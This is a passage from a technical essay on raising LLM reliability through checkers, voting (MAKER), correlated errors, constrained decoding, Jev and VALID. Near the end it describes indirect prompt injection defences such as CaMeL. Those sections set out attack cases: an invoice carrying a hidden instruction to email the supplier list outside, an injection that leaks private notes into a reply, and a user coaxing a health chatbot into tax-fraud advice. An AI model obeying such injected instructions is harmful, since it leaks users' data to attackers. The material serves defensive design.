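Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, so the extra samples look like a pure improvement. A high-reliability mode has to count abstentions separately. In every row of the table, one in ten delivered answers is wrong. More samples raise the share of requests that get an answer, but they don't make those answers more reliable, and they double the number of wrong answers that reach users.

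Raising the ceiling to 99.9% requires a better checker. If it still accepts 90% of right answers, its false acceptance rate f must satisfy 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5f) = 0.999, which gives f ≈ 0.09%, about a hundredth of the original 10%. Each additional nine requires another tenfold reduction. Harder questions require an even stricter checker. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the original checker's ceiling falls to 50%, and reaching 99.9% requires a false acceptance rate of about 0.01%.

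Real workloads mix easy and hard questions, which makes heavy sampling riskier. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 1% of the time, with the same checker as before. With one sample per question, about 88% of the delivered answers are correct, because the checker rejects most attempts at the hard questions. If the system keeps sampling until an answer passes, that figure falls to about 54%, because nearly every hard question eventually yields an accepted answer and more than nine in ten of those are wrong.

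With a sound checker for the error in question, f is zero and the ceiling disappears. In the original example, 12 samples would then return a correct answer more than 99.9% of the time, and the system would abstain the rest of the time. The extra compute makes the system return an answer more often, but the guarantee that the answer is free of that error comes only from the checker.

### Checkers get worse as models improve

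A false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the model being checked. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from more accurate models, and Iyengar confirmed this with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set determined which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are presumably subtler, so a short list of tests is less likely to catch them.

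The stronger model may still do better because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. But if it solves a problem 90% of the time and the tests accept every correct program and 31% of wrong ones, its accuracy can't exceed about 97%, well short of what most people would call high reliability.

Checkers that give a score instead of a verdict are easier to repair. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, and the pattern disappeared. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure its checker's error rate again instead of relying on the old one.

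Checkers also reduce the number of problems solved when they reject correct work. In a test on real software faults, an agent fixed 32.5% in one attempt. The share fell to 25.1% when the system submitted only fixes that a language-model checker rated at least 50% likely to work.

### When more judges make matters worse

Many systems use a language model, usually called a judge, to check answers. Taking a majority vote among several judges makes the check more reliable if their mistakes are independent. But if most judges accept the same plausible wrong answers, the majority will accept them more consistently than a single judge would.

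The ceiling depends on the ratio of wrong answers accepted to right answers accepted. Iyengar proves that using a majority of judges lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of the samples are correct, and the judges always accept 90% of those and always reject the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible and have a 75% chance of passing a single judgement, while the others have a 5% chance. A single judgement therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, which puts the ceiling at 56%. A majority of very many judgements accepts all the plausible wrong answers and none of the others, so it accepts 60% of the wrong answers and the ceiling drops to 50%.

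Real judges behaved this way on some tasks. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, so the eight extra judgements mostly added little on this benchmark.

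On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges were useful. A majority vote of nine judgements accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judgement did, and with 64 samples per question it raised the share of correct results by 4.8 percentage points. A developer would have needed labelled examples to know in advance which of the two cases applied.

The same correlation limits the benefit of using a second model to generate answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail the same mathematics problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems both models failed at least 95% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about five points to sampling coverage, but the measured gain was 1.6.

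Iyengar built these effects into a planning tool called SPLIT, which uses a small labelled trial to decide how to divide a budget between models, samples and checks. In each setting tested, some version of the tool came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Even when the budget is divided well, a/s still limits the result. The tool's formula assumes that samples for the same question are independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias its predictions when N is large.

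### Facts the model does not have

Some questions have answers that cannot be worked out, such as a little-known person's birthday. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit for such questions that applies to longer reasoning, voting and any other method that only queries a fixed model.

The proof follows the path that information takes. The correct answer A influences the training data and, through it, the trained model M. The model produces a transcript T, which may contain one long chain of reasoning or a million short samples. The final response R depends only on the question and the transcript. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It cannot increase along a chain like this one, so

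I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

The response therefore contains no more information about the correct answer than the model did before anyone asked. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this into an error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the training data contained nothing about the person, I(A; M) is zero and the error rate is at least 88%. A pure guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the inequality is loose, but it holds for any amount of compute. To be right about birthdays 99.9% of the time, a model must have stored at least 7.5 of the 8.5 bits.

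The theorem assumes that the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Many real facts are related, however, and a model can sometimes deduce a date from other things it knows. It may also have stored the answer but fail to recall it at low effort, in which case longer reasoning can help. Zhao and colleagues call such questions compute-limited, and they call questions information-limited when the model lacks the information to answer them.

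Abstentions count as errors in this theorem, so it limits how many questions a system can answer correctly, not how reliable its answers can be. A system that always recognized when it lacked the knowledge to answer could still meet a strict guarantee, but it would answer fewer questions. However, more reasoning made several of the tested models less likely to abstain.

The theorem's limit does not apply to a model with a search tool, because retrieved documents add information that the model did not have. It also does not apply to a checker with its own source of facts, such as a supplier database, but it does apply to a second run of the same model. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the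 share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. With search, greater effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. At the higher effort with search, the model left 39% of the questions unanswered, and about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

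## Splitting long tasks into small steps decided by vote

The strongest case for using more compute to make AI more reliable comes from a puzzle that a small, cheap model solved in November 2025. In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and a single wrong move can spoil everything after it. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts that Apple researchers had found that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. Cognizant's AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin then built MAKER, a system that made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

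### How MAKER works

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Under the strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the reasoning behind earlier moves, so muddled reasoning at one step can't carry over to the next.

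For each step, MAKER keeps sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Easy steps finish after k votes, and contested ones need more.

MAKER also discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples again. The team reasoned that such replies come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. In one example, the model tried to move a disk from underneath another, wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think" and repeated the same arguments until it reached the 2,048-token limit. The format test also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it is partly a checker written for this puzzle.

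### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose a reply is correct with probability p, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the correct answer wins after c wrong votes, it must have c + k votes. Any particular order of those votes has probability pᶜ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᶜ. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pᶜ(1 − p)ᶜ⁺ᵏ. Whatever c is, the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. Every winning sequence has one such mirror image, so the wrong answer's total chance of winning is also ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the correct answer's. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

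chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task of s steps with the same p at each,

chance of a perfect run = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of a perfect run | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.1 million |
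| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.3 million |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer, so it allows a task about 99 times as long for the same chance of success. The lead needed for a target chance t is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. It grows with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. A task of 100 million steps would need only k = 5 for a 99% chance of a perfect run.

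The steps have to be small for this to work. If each call covered 100 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only 37% of replies would contain no errors. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### The million-step run

The team first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the full run. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token among the proprietary models. But gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the team found its hosting service less dependable.

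For gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of three votes was enough for a projected 95% chance of a perfect run, which by the formula requires an error rate below about 0.36% per step. The run needed at least 3.1 million calls. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of voting, so later rounds added almost nothing to the cost.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The smallest disk was on the first peg, disk 13 was alone on the second, and the third held a pile with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Many replies instead moved disk 13 onto disk 14, as if disk 14 were on top of its pile. These replies recorded the new position in two different ways, which split the votes for the wrong move between two candidates. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew more samples afterwards.

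To see how often errors repeated, the team counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the team should have found at most one or two such steps. It found many more when the system accepted long replies and tried to repair faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies removed some of the repeated errors. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones, but long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

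### The conditions behind the formula

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. In practice it varies, and one bad step can ruin the run. If the model gives the correct answer to some step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the correct answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. Voting is reliable only when the correct answer is the model's most likely one, and here that must be true at each of more than a million steps.

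The team checked for repeated errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step failed both times. But the sample covered only about 1% of the task. If the model always failed on ten steps in the full puzzle, the sample would have missed all ten about 91% of the time. The projected 95% was therefore a forecast, not a guarantee, which would have required showing that the model was more likely to give the right answer than any other at every step.

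People also gave MAKER its strategy and divided the task into steps. In a smaller experiment, the system broke up multiplication problems by itself, voting on how to split each one as well as on the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

An obvious objection is that none of this needs a language model. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that any student in an introductory computer science course should be able to write a program that solves Towers of Hanoi. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, argues that the important question is whether systems built with language models can play the game, and that they have been able to for several generations of models. Brooker asked Kiro, an AI programming tool, to build one.

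The MAKER team chose the puzzle because the correct answer to every step is known, so errors are easy to count. Supplying the strategy also separates carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant describes the result as executing a known plan and says planning and idea generation are still to come.

That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the objection still holds for any step that a program can do. In the invoice system, ordinary code should add up the line items. Voting is worth the extra compute on steps that no simple program can do, such as reading a total from a blurred scan. Those are also the steps where p is hardest to measure, and where models in *Humanity's First Exam* often made the same mistake repeatedly.

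### Tests on less tidy tasks

Voting can stop working when a puzzle gets slightly harder. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting by a lead of three on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, thousands of times fewer than the Hanoi run. OpenAI's o4-mini was given the strategy and made one move per call. At n = 11, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%, but at n = 12, which takes 168 moves, the rate with voting was 16%.

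The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out a checker when copying a long run of identical red ones. A larger vote can't correct these errors. In the longest puzzles, other models often gave the same wrong answer in all 16 or 17 samples, so even a unanimous vote was poor evidence that a step was right.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy makes the steps less isolated from each other. When samples disagree, their system has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then pools the predictions for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 100% at n = 11 and 56% at n = 12, using about four times as many tokens as plain voting. The hard moves differed considerably between models, so voting across different models might do better on this puzzle. These models are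 several generations old, and newer ones may not fail at the same length.

Voting has worked on another long calculation. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 dependent calls. One copy of the model tracked the procedure, while other copies with no memory did each operation in groups of three and voted on the result. They could compute the fingerprint without an exact arithmetic tool. Their typical remaining error was to find the right sum and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2³². However, short programs can do both MD5 and Towers of Hanoi perfectly.

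Business tasks are harder to divide into isolated steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on value-added tax, warns that one wrong classification can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. Multiplying the steps' success rates can then underestimate the overall success rate when errors tend to occur in the same hard cases, or overestimate it when handoffs between agents introduce new errors.

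*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes splitting enterprise tasks into small steps decided by vote. Its main error model assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed, though the paper also considers what happens when that assumption is relaxed. Different seeds make the draws for a given question independent, but they don't help with a question that the model usually gets wrong.

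### Programs written by independent teams

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides between the outputs. The method is expected to be very reliable because the teams are assumed to make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

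Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

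Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

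Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They stress that voting can still help, but less than it would if failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

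Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when 115 such failures were expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error of drawing the circle through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

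Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This improvement depended heavily on one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures and which any two good ones could outvote. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed the rare mistakes, but the trios that did fail averaged 416 failures each, because two of their three members usually had the same fault.

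A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

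### Errors shared across models

Different models often make the same mistakes outside programming, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

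When models make the same mistakes, a large panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

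*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will surprise most others.

A system can also use disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. This is abstention, and the errors that get through are the ones both programs share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

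chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%.

Choosing models from different families is the usual way to lower the correlation. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they judged claims by reading the models' internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. In the example with 10% error rates, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0%.

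## Ruling errors out by restricting outputs and actions

Majority voting cannot remove a mistake that a model makes more often than it gives the correct answer. The surrounding software can, if it makes the incorrect output or action impossible, however likely the model is to attempt it. This requires no estimate of the model's error rate, and it works whether the error arises by chance or from an attack. But the software has to apply the restriction without knowing the right answer, so the method works best on errors of form, scope and permission.

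### Constrained decoding

Anthropic's structured outputs, which restrict a model's tokens with a grammar, are an example of *constrained decoding*. The grammar is a set of rules that defines every legal output, and the software applies it as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could still lead to a legal output.
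3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1.
4. It draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again, until the grammar allows the output to end.

A small invoice record might look like this:

`{"supplier": "S-114", "total": 1580.00, "due": "2026-12-31"}`

The grammar fixes the field names and their order, and requires two decimals in the total and a due date in year-month-day form. With made-up probabilities, four of the steps could go like this:

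| Position in the record | Model's probabilities | Legal next tokens | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Here" 60%, "{" 40% | "{" | "{" 100% |
| Start of the total | "1" 54%, "€" 40%, "7" 6% | Digits | "1" 90%, "7" 10% |
| After 1580.00 | "," 70%, "EUR" 30% | "," | "," 100% |
| Start of the due date | "end" 80%, "2" 20% | Digits | "2" 100% |

In the last row, the model would usually have copied "end of month" from the invoice, but the mask forces it to write a date.

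A commentary republished by O'Reilly points out that the same technique could make a model play only legal chess moves. Most commercial services offer the technique only for JSON, the data format of the record above. Developers who run open models themselves can use other grammars, including those for nested structures.

### Perfect form and the wrong amount

Suppose the model misreads the total:

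`{"supplier": "S-114", "total": 1850.00, "due": "2026-12-31"}`

After the first digit, 5 and 8 are both legal, so the grammar doesn't affect the choice between them. This record is as well formed as the correct one, and paying it would cost the company an extra 270.

A developer can tighten the grammar for each invoice. If the invoice contains machine-readable text, the software can allow only amounts that appear in it, which excludes 1,850 unless the text includes that figure. The model can still copy the subtotal or last month's balance by mistake. To write a grammar that allows only the correct total, the developer would already have to know that total, which would make the model unnecessary for this task.

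A strict grammar can also cause errors. If the due date is illegible but the field must hold a date, the model has to make one up. The grammar should therefore allow a value such as "unreadable", so that the invoice goes to a clerk.

The guarantee also fails if the model hits its length limit before it finishes the record. If the record is in JSON, a parser will reject it because the final bracket is missing. A format with one line item per row is riskier, because a list that stops after 40 of its 60 rows can look complete. The software should check why the model stopped, and treat a truncated record as an abstention.

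### Programs that respect types

A grammar can ensure that a program has balanced brackets and properly formed statements, but many programming mistakes depend on what the program has already defined, such as using a variable that doesn't exist or putting text where a number belongs. Type-constrained decoding extends the mask to these mistakes by keeping a list of the names in scope and their types, and removing any token that cannot lead to a program that passes the type checker.

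This requires looking ahead. Suppose that an invoice in the program has a text field called `supplier` and a numeric field called `total`, and the model has written the following:

`let amount: number = invoice.`

The obvious continuation is `total`, but `supplier` must also be allowed because `invoice.supplier.length` is a number. The software therefore has to search for any chain of fields and operations that ends in the required type. It can let the model write `supplier` but can't let it end the statement there.

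Type-constrained decoding excludes type errors, but code that passes a type check can still be wrong. With `invoice.supplier.length`, the program would run without an error message and record the number of characters in the supplier's name as the amount to pay.

### How masking can change the answer

Masking works on one token at a time, so it can push a model into an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. Suppose an invoice comes from Northgate, which is not an approved supplier. The supplier field accepts only the word "unlisted" or an approved name, such as "Northern". Without masking, the model would write "Northgate" 89.1% of the time, "Northern" 0.9% and "unlisted" 10%.

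The model writes names in pieces. The first piece is "North" with a probability of 90%, and the mask allows it because an approved name begins with it. After "North", the model gives "gate" a probability of 99% and "ern" 1%. The mask removes "gate", so "ern" becomes certain. Northern is therefore recorded as the supplier 90% of the time.

The developer could instead let the model write freely, discard illegal answers and try again. "Unlisted" would then win 10 times out of every 10.9, or about 92% of the time. In general, if p(y) is the chance that the unconstrained model writes the legal output y, the two methods return y with these probabilities:

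discarding and retrying: p(y) / (total probability of all legal outputs)

masking: p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the share of the model's probability that falls on legal tokens at step t of generating y. For "Northern", Z is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, which multiplies its probability by 100. Retrying avoids this distortion but takes about nine attempts on average in this example. A low Z is also a useful warning, since it means the model put most of its probability on tokens the grammar forbids.

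The distortion disappears when every legal answer is a single token, because masking then gives the same result as discarding invalid answers and retrying. Masking also changes little if the model already follows the format. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, a study of a commercial classification model, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) measured this for two open comparison models. They gave each possible answer a one-token code and restricted the models to those codes. Before masking, the median share of probability on valid codes was 99.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 100.0% for Gemma-4-E4B, and the share was at least 93% for 99% of questions.

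Asking for a format can change which answer the model is most likely to give, so a high share on valid codes doesn't show that the format is harmless. The O'Reilly commentary warns that forcing a model to write JSON may hurt its performance. One plausible cause is putting the answer first in the record, which leaves the model no tokens to work it out. Letting the model reason freely first and constraining only the final record avoids that problem.

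### Models that can only choose a label

Some models produce no text. In September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, which answers questions about a document or other data by choosing from possibilities that the developer defines. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A "Choice" picks one option from a list, a "Score" places the data on a scale, and a "Noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. Jev also returns a probability for each option.

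Diogo Almeida, the company's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "can't hallucinate" and never makes type errors. The claim about type errors follows from the design. If the developer lists the eight sections of the spending policy, Jev cannot cite section 9. But it can pick section 3 when the right answer is section 5, which would mislead a clerk just as much. In the German trade publication KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) likewise concludes in *Jev* that the design excludes type errors but not hallucinations.

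Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, without giving it examples or tuning the questions on the test data. It correctly classified 96.5% of film reviews as positive or negative, and correctly sorted 79.7% of bank customers' requests into 77 fine-grained, partly overlapping categories. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37, so it is not an unusually weak model.

One of the tests, CLINC150, has 150 categories of request and an extra option for requests that fit none of them. Jev chose the extra option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there and gave the other 22.4% a label for something the user had not asked for. Without the extra option, all of these requests would have been mislabeled. A list of labels therefore needs a "none" option, as the supplier field does, and a developer still has to measure how often the model chooses it.

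Jev was also unreliable at judging whether a document supports a claim, the kind of check that would catch an unsupported reason in the invoice system. Its accuracy, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally, was 78.6% across 11 sources and ranged from 59.8% to 90.6%.

Almeida does not promise that every label is right. The company argues that because Jev's probabilities match its accuracy, software can act on confident answers and treat the others differently. Deußer and colleagues found that the probabilities largely matched accuracy on Choice questions, but that yes-or-no questions needed adjusted thresholds. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, also warns that developers have to test the probabilities for each use.

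The probabilities may be too coarse for very high reliability. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on Jev, reports that they range from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. If the service rounds to the nearest step, a reported 1.00 could mean 99.5% or 99.999%, and a company that needs 99.99% reliability cannot tell which. The audit also cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated identical requests.

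### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

A chatbot that has to write sentences can't be restricted to a label, but its operator may still want to exclude whole subjects. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health service's chatbot that a user tries to trick into helping with tax fraud. The paper's method, VALID, limits the probability of any particular off-topic answer, and the limit holds for every possible prompt.

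VALID uses a capable main model and a small guide model. The team trains the guide from scratch on text from the permitted subject, so it gives very low probability to anything else. The guide also never sees the user's prompt. For each request, the system works as follows:

1. The main model writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that the main model gives the answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives it.
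3. If L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where k is a threshold that the developer sets, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise the system tries again, and it abstains after T failed attempts.

The guarantee follows from the third step. On any one attempt, the chance that the main model writes y is L(y|x). If that is more than 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the system rejects y. If it is less, then y was at most that likely to begin with. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large, so for every prompt x

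chance that the system returns y ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker cannot raise the limit by rewording the prompt. In an illustration by Emde and colleagues, the main model gives each token of an answer a probability of 10%. The guide gives each token 5% if the answer is on topic and 1% if it is not. With k = 2, the system accepts ratios of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic answer, whose ratio is 2, and rejects the off-topic one, whose ratio is 10. To get the off-topic answer accepted, an attacker would need a prompt that lowers the main model's probability to an average of 4% per token or less. If the answer has 20 tokens, the main model would then produce it with a probability of at most 0.04²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

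The team tested the method on three subjects:

| Permitted subject | Main model | Guide's size | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109.3 million | News on other subjects, plus the text above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

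With k set so that the system refused 10% of valid answers, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples in all three cases. To bring the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic sample in the medical test, the system had to refuse about 15% of valid answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the share of questions that the main model answered correctly without the system refusing the corresponding answer fell from 73.4% without the restriction to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

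Each limit applies to one exact answer. Advice on tax fraud can be worded in astronomically many ways, and the chance that the chatbot gives some such advice is the sum of the chances of each wording. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this sum, and instead use the highest limit found in a finite sample of off-topic answers. They suggest that a service with 10 requests a second could aim for a limit of 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one answer from the sample per year. That arithmetic works for a single answer, but over a year's 315 million requests, 1,000 sampled answers that were all at the limit could appear up to 315 times in total.

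Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, VALID can also let through answers to off-topic questions. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The team suggests training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. A small guide also cannot distinguish good advice from its opposite when both use similar words, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but cannot keep it from giving bad medical advice.

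### Separating instructions from data

An agent can do harm with well-formed output. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. An invoice might contain an instruction to email the supplier list to an outside address. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text and cannot always distinguish them.

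Detectors catch only some of these attacks. In a small test with 116 examples, Jev raised no false alarms at its default threshold but caught half of the injections. Training models to ignore injected instructions also reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A privileged model writes a Python program for the task after seeing the user's request and the list of available tools, but none of the outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data and answers questions about it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

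For an invoice, the program might fetch the document, get the total from the quarantined model, compare it with the purchase order, and either pay or call a clerk. The injected line about the supplier list reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. The program contains no step that sends email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. This rules out errors in which outside data makes the agent take an action that the program does not contain.

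The attacker can still influence the data. If the injected text causes the quarantined model to report a false total, the program may pay when it should have called the clerk, because the plan already included both branches. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which an agent reads private notes and then sends a reply. The injection adds no action, but it causes the quarantined model to copy the notes into the reply, which the program then sends.

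Tracking where values come from can prevent that leak. In the paper's example, the interpreter labels anything computed from the notes as private, and a monitor blocks it from being sent. The proof holds no matter how the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks the reply when there is no attack, so the system never completes the user's task.

CaMeL usually loses much less than that. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Some loss is hard to avoid because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the right actions depend on the email's text, but CaMeL doesn't let that text determine the agent's actions.

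### Several agents, and looser designs

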